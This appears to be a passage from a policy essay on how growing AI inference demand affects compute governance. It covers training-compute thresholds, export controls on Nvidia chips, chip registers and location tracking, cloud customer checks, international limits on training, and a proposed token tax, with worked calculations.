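| Detectable | 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts | Weakens it, because large sites become common and inference can run in small ones |
| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it | Strengthens it while other chips are hard to find |
| Countable | Chips have known speeds, and inspectors can count them | Weakens it, because the same percentage error covers more chips |
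| Made by few firms | One company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips | Little effect at first, though high prices attract rivals |

Sastry and colleagues also explained why regulating only the use of AI would not be enough. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so regulators could not find every copy, and thieves could run a stolen model out of their reach. A single dangerous answer, such as the design of a pathogen, can do great harm even if only a few chips produced it. They therefore wanted governments to monitor model development as well, since training needs thousands of chips.

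Inference was already the larger use of AI chips. Google put it at 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90 per cent of its AI workload. Since then, developers have learned to make a model more capable by using more inference on each question, which causes problems for rules about training.

### Scarce chips and idle chips

A chip shortage has some of the effects regulators want. While sellers ration chips, a customer turned away by one provider will struggle to find another, and the provider loses little because someone else will take the capacity. Developers also have to take chips away from paying customers to train bigger models, which discourages the largest training runs.

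In a glut, sellers need every customer, so they are more tempted to accept suspicious ones. Developers put their spare chips into training, so development may speed up while investors lose money. Cheap chips also let more people afford a large training run. A run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours on the chips in the example below. That costs about $79 million at the break-even rent of $1.14 an hour, but $21 million at 30 cents.

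A glut would also let governments rent idle chips cheaply to test models or support public research. Smuggling would be less profitable, because a smuggler's profit depends on the gap between a chip's price where it is legal and its price where it is banned.

The evidence for late 2026 points to a shortage, which makes most chip rules more effective. Regulators who judge the rules by how they work now could overestimate how well they would work in a glut.

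### A training run of 10^26 operations

California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Suppose each chip delivers 4×10^14 operations a second, and the run lasts 90 days of 86,400 seconds. The number of chips is

N = 10^26 / (4×10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

These chips draw about 41 megawatts before cooling, based on the power use Sastry and colleagues give for H100 systems. That would have stood out in 2023, when only about 140 data centres worldwide had more than 100 megawatts of capacity. By the end of 2025, the Blackwell racks that Epoch AI counted could together draw about 140 times as much power as this run.

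Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 8.5 million Blackwells. The run would need less than 0.4 per cent of them, even if a Blackwell were no faster than the chip in the example. If the stock keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, that share falls to about 0.1 per cent by the end of 2026 and 0.03 per cent by the end of 2027.

Inference makes a forbidden training run harder to find because the same chips can do both. An inspector can't tell from the building or the electricity bill whether a million busy chips are answering questions or training a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting. The data centre records what its chips did, and a verifier checks the record, partly by re-running some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator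 has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

If the limit is C operations, the fleet has N chips of speed s, and the period is T seconds, the unexplained share of chip time has to stay below

u = C / (N·s·T)

A training run at a limit of 10^26 operations would use 3.2 per cent of a million-chip fleet's capacity over 90 days. If the fleet grows 3.4-fold, that share falls to 0.9 per cent. Inference fleets also keep spare capacity for busy hours, and a developer can pause a training run and resume it when customers are asleep. If the million-chip fleet is idle 30 per cent of the time, nine such runs could fit into the idle time. An operator therefore has to prove that it did not use this time for training.

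Limiting the connections between chips may be a better way to separate training from inference. Training one model on 32,000 chips takes about 450 racks of 72, which constantly exchange large amounts of data. Text inference can run inside one rack. Epoch AI estimated that an older Blackwell rack generates up to 400,000 tokens a second on short requests while processing eight times as many input tokens. At four bytes a token, that is about 115 megabits a second in and out of the rack, which a gigabit home connection could carry. *Mechanisms to Verify* therefore describes a cap on this traffic as especially promising.

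The cap would become more burdensome as agents spread, because moving stored results for long requests between chips and shared storage takes far more bandwidth than sending the text itself. Images and video also take more bandwidth than text. A cap that barely affects a chat service could therefore slow the uses that are growing fastest.

### Thresholds for training

The EU's AI Act applies extra requirements to general-purpose models trained with 10^25 operations, which would take the chips in the example nine days. California's SB 53 combines a 10^26 threshold with a revenue test. A US executive order under President Biden also used 10^26, but the government has since rescinded it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares such rules and finds that none places an obligation on inference.

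Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that this gap weakens the thresholds. He cites evidence that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve a model's performance as much as training it with three to ten times as much compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference. That assumes each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 5.6 times the training compute. If each were worth only three times, the model would perform like one trained with 8×10^25 operations, below California's threshold but well above the EU's.

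Heavy inference is expensive, which limits the problem. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 10,000 times as much computing costs $100. Few companies would pay that for every customer's question, but someone seeking help with a weapon may need only a few answers. Ord also notes that the gains from more computing often level off after a few orders of magnitude, although developers keep finding ways to extend them.

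His conclusion became milder during 2025. In the abstract of the February version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he expected inference scaling to "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. By October he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" them. He added that governments need not abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute. The later view fits his evidence better, since a model above the threshold can use extra inference too.

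Of the four factors behind inference demand, growth in tokens per task weakens a threshold, but growth in users or tasks does not, because answering more ordinary questions doesn't make a model more capable. A regulator checking whether a threshold still works should therefore track the length of requests and hidden reasoning.

Efficiency gains would erode thresholds even if inference stopped growing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express a model's performance p as

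p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer invests, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. This has an access effect, because more developers can afford a given performance, and a performance effect, because each developer gets more for the same money. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

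The operations needed for that task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If language models improved at the same rate, then in two and a half years a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model trained today with 10^26. A fixed threshold would then no longer cover some models as capable as those it once covered, while cheaper chips would let more developers reach it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

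Pilz and colleagues still think it is useful to monitor the developers that spend the most. The performance effect keeps those developers ahead, so dangerous capabilities should appear in their models first. Overseeing a few companies therefore gives time to prepare defences before others catch up. There is less time if a leading developer publishes its model for anyone to download.

Ord suggests two possible changes. Regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, for models trained to reason at length. This would cover more models but make a simple rule less clear. Alternatively, they could test what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU can do this, because its AI Office can designate a model as risky based on its capabilities, and the code of practice for the AI Act already calls for developers to account for inference. SB 53 does not allow such a change.

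Developers also run inference during training, when they use a model's long answers to teach its successor. This computation counts towards the EU threshold. But Ord points out that the EU's oversight starts only when a company puts the model on the European market, so a developer could use a much stronger model internally without anyone outside knowing.

### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and approves some, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. In late 2026 Congress was close to tightening the rules. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

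- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese firms that use such chips remotely in overseas data centres, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

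The Commerce Department had already acted on its own, releasing an interim rule in November to close a gap in the existing controls (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

Growing inference demand has two opposite effects on export controls. If a model's ability depends on how much computing it uses for each task, a country short of chips gets fewer or worse answers even from a model it has stolen or downloaded. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks, which makes a limit on the number of chips more powerful. But inference doesn't need one huge data centre, and more suppliers can provide it, so Ord expects export controls to become less effective at stopping AI from spreading. The ban on remote access is meant to address the second effect, and it will work only if foreign data centres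 know who their customers are.

A shortage also lowers the cost of the controls to the seller. If other buyers are waiting, Nvidia can sell them the chips it may not send to China. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his and now said it was in favour. Strong demand elsewhere or politics may explain the change. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quotes lawmakers and advocates who thought a scandal around the company had made new chip laws more likely.

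Equipment makers face a larger loss. ASML, for example, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML could service restricted machines with US permission. Beijing objects to all three measures, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its complaint in July. In a glut, Nvidia would have unsold chips and a reason to object too.

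### Finding the chips

Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register of AI chips, which would show regulators who owns enough of them to train a leading model. The register would have to be more accurate as the stock of chips grows. If it missed 1 per cent of the 8.5 million Blackwell equivalents at the end of 2025, the unregistered chips could complete two or three training runs of 10^26 operations every 90 days. After another year of growth, 1 per cent of the stock could complete nine. The owners would still have to bring the chips together for a run, which is harder than hiding them separately.

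The Chip Security Act deals only with the location of exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply: inspections of facilities, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Timing the signals can make them hard to fake. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because the answer can be delayed but not sped up.

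The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm his account. Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster, though. Faisal reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

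Rehman (2026), who acknowledges having no legal experience, raises two practical objections in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose the tracking method, and one option is "periodic" inspection. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the tracking requirement. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, companies would install more than twice the existing stock of chips in that year, and chips exported in the meantime might leave without any tracking.

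Inspections get more expensive as inference spreads chips over more sites. Automatic signals cost about the same per chip no matter how many chips there are, so growing demand is a reason to prefer them to inspections. Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and a shortage makes smuggling more profitable.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

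A developer without its own chips has to rent them, so a cloud provider can check who the customer is and report large training runs. A run of 10^26 operations takes 69 million chip-hours, which is easy to notice on one bill. But as inference grows, honest customers will have bills of that size too, so size alone will no longer be suspicious. The provider will then have to know what the chips are being used for. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that the largest cloud companies already record how much computing a customer uses and whether it looks like training or inference.

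Ord expects customer checks to become less effective because many more companies can supply inference than can host a large training run. A customer who fails one company's check can try another. Checks based on volume would also miss harmful inference, because a few dozen chips can run one copy of a model, and a customer using so few would not stand out among thousands of ordinary customers.

Customers could also split a training run among providers. With ten providers, each would see only about 3,200 chips in use, a number that many inference customers will soon need. Splitting is difficult today because training needs fast connections, but researchers are working on distributed training, which runs across distant clusters over slower links. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats distributed training as one of the main ways somebody could train a dangerous model without using a large, monitored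 cluster.

Customer checks work only if providers are willing to refuse business. A provider that is already rationing its customers loses little by turning one away. If rents fell towards the cost of electricity, a struggling provider would lose money on every customer it refused. Governments that want checks to continue during a glut would have to make them compulsory and penalise providers who skip them.

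### Limits on the pace of development

Sastry and colleagues listed slowing the overall pace of AI as one possible use of control over chips, though they disagreed about which of their ideas were desirable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight more recent proposals for international agreements, four of which specify numerical limits. The chip counts below are based on the speed from the worked example.

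| First author of proposal | Bans training runs above | Chips needed to reach the limit in 90 days | Bans processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 operations | 3,200 | No limit given |
| Scher | 10^24 | 320 | No ban, but licences or monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti | 10^27 | 320,000 | 10^19 a second (25,000 chips) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 320,000 | 10^20 a second (250,000 chips) |

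A limit on computing speed also sets a minimum time for a run of a given size. A run of 10^27 operations would take at least 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, under Miotti's limits and at least 116 days under Aguirre's. A government could therefore slow development without reducing the size of the largest permitted model.

The speed limits are hard to apply to inference, because a company that serves many customers may need far more than 25,000 chips without doing any of the work the limits are meant to prevent. If the limit applied to a whole data centre, companies would have to spread inference over more buildings at some extra cost. If it applied only to chips with fast connections between them, companies could keep the chips in one building and slow the links between them, but inspectors would have to check the wiring. Under Scher's threshold of 16 H100s, even a single 72-chip rack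 would need a licence or monitoring, so regulators would have to oversee nearly the whole inference industry.

Enforcing the strictest limits also requires nearly perfect accounting of chip use. A run of 10^24 operations uses 320 chips for 90 days, so an operator with a million chips would have to account for more than 99.96 per cent of their chip time over that period to rule out such a run. Sastry and colleagues recommended that governments leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, which is hard to do with a limit this low.

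According to *The Closing Window*, limits on training work only if developers need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models and models below the limit are not dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition, and using more inference per task threatens the second. Governments could respond by restricting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, but a lower size limit would mean tracking more chips and intruding on more owners. They could also ask internet providers to look for data traffic from distributed training, though a skilled developer might disguise it.

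Strong inference demand helps supporters of a slowdown in one way. If training stops, chip owners can sell inference instead, so a pause costs them much less than it would in a glut. Whether a pause would ruin investors therefore depends on demand for inference. But inference revenue also pays for the next generation of chips, which developers can use for training as soon as the pause ends. At current growth, a one-year pause would end with more than three times as many chips available.

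### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax inference directly. Their token tax would add a percentage to the price when a company sells AI output. They want it to replace the revenue governments would lose if AI displaced workers, since taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies or data centres would benefit too.

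They consider the objection that a tax would keep AI prices up and so weaken the Jevons effect, in which cheaper AI should spread through the economy and make everyone richer. They answer that governments could delay the tax until AI companies' profits pass a threshold, so that cheap AI spreads first. They also claim that the harm from unemployment and inequality outweighs the benefit of lower prices, but they give no estimate of either.

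The rapid fall in prices supports their conclusion better than this answer does. If the price of a fixed level of ability keeps falling by 71 per cent a year, a 10 per cent tax sets prices back by four weeks, and even a 100 per cent tax by less than seven months. The average price paid falls much more slowly, so by that measure a 10 per cent tax sets prices back about six months. A 10 per cent tax would cut token use by 6 to 13 per cent if the elasticity is between 0.7 and 1.5. That would not stop a Jevons effect, although a much higher tax might.

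The main alternative to a token tax is a tax on operations, which Irwin and colleagues think would be easier to audit. They prefer to tax tokens because a company that learned to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations would pay half as much operations tax, even though the tokens replace just as much human work. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also fall by half if the company passed the saving on to its customers. Only a fixed tax per token would stay the same, and it would be highest relative to price for the cheapest models.

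They would also exempt AI services that businesses sell to other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. But an employer who replaces staff with agents is a business buying tokens for its own production, so the exemption may cover much of the activity the tax is supposed to balance. Most of the growth in paid tokens comes from such businesses.

Cloud providers would collect the tax and check token counts in up to three stages. They would first try to verify the count from outside the model, then charge a standard rate for that type of model if they could not, and finally ask for access to its internal workings. The first two methods are unsolved research problems, so in practice the tax would need the third, which companies resist because it exposes their trade secrets. Hidden reasoning tokens make outside checks harder, and inference scaling produces more of them.

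Irwin and colleagues also expect opposition from the United States, which threatened tariffs in response to European taxes on digital services, and suggest that groups of countries act together. They answer complaints about bureaucracy by arguing that administration would cost far less than the tax revenue governments stand to lose. That is plausible if AI displaces many workers but hard to defend otherwise.

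Companies that run downloadable models on their own chips would escape the tax, because no cloud provider sees their tokens. A higher tax would lead more companies to run models this way. To catch them, Irwin and colleagues would use the chip register that Sastry and colleagues proposed, so a government that cannot track chips would struggle to tax tokens.
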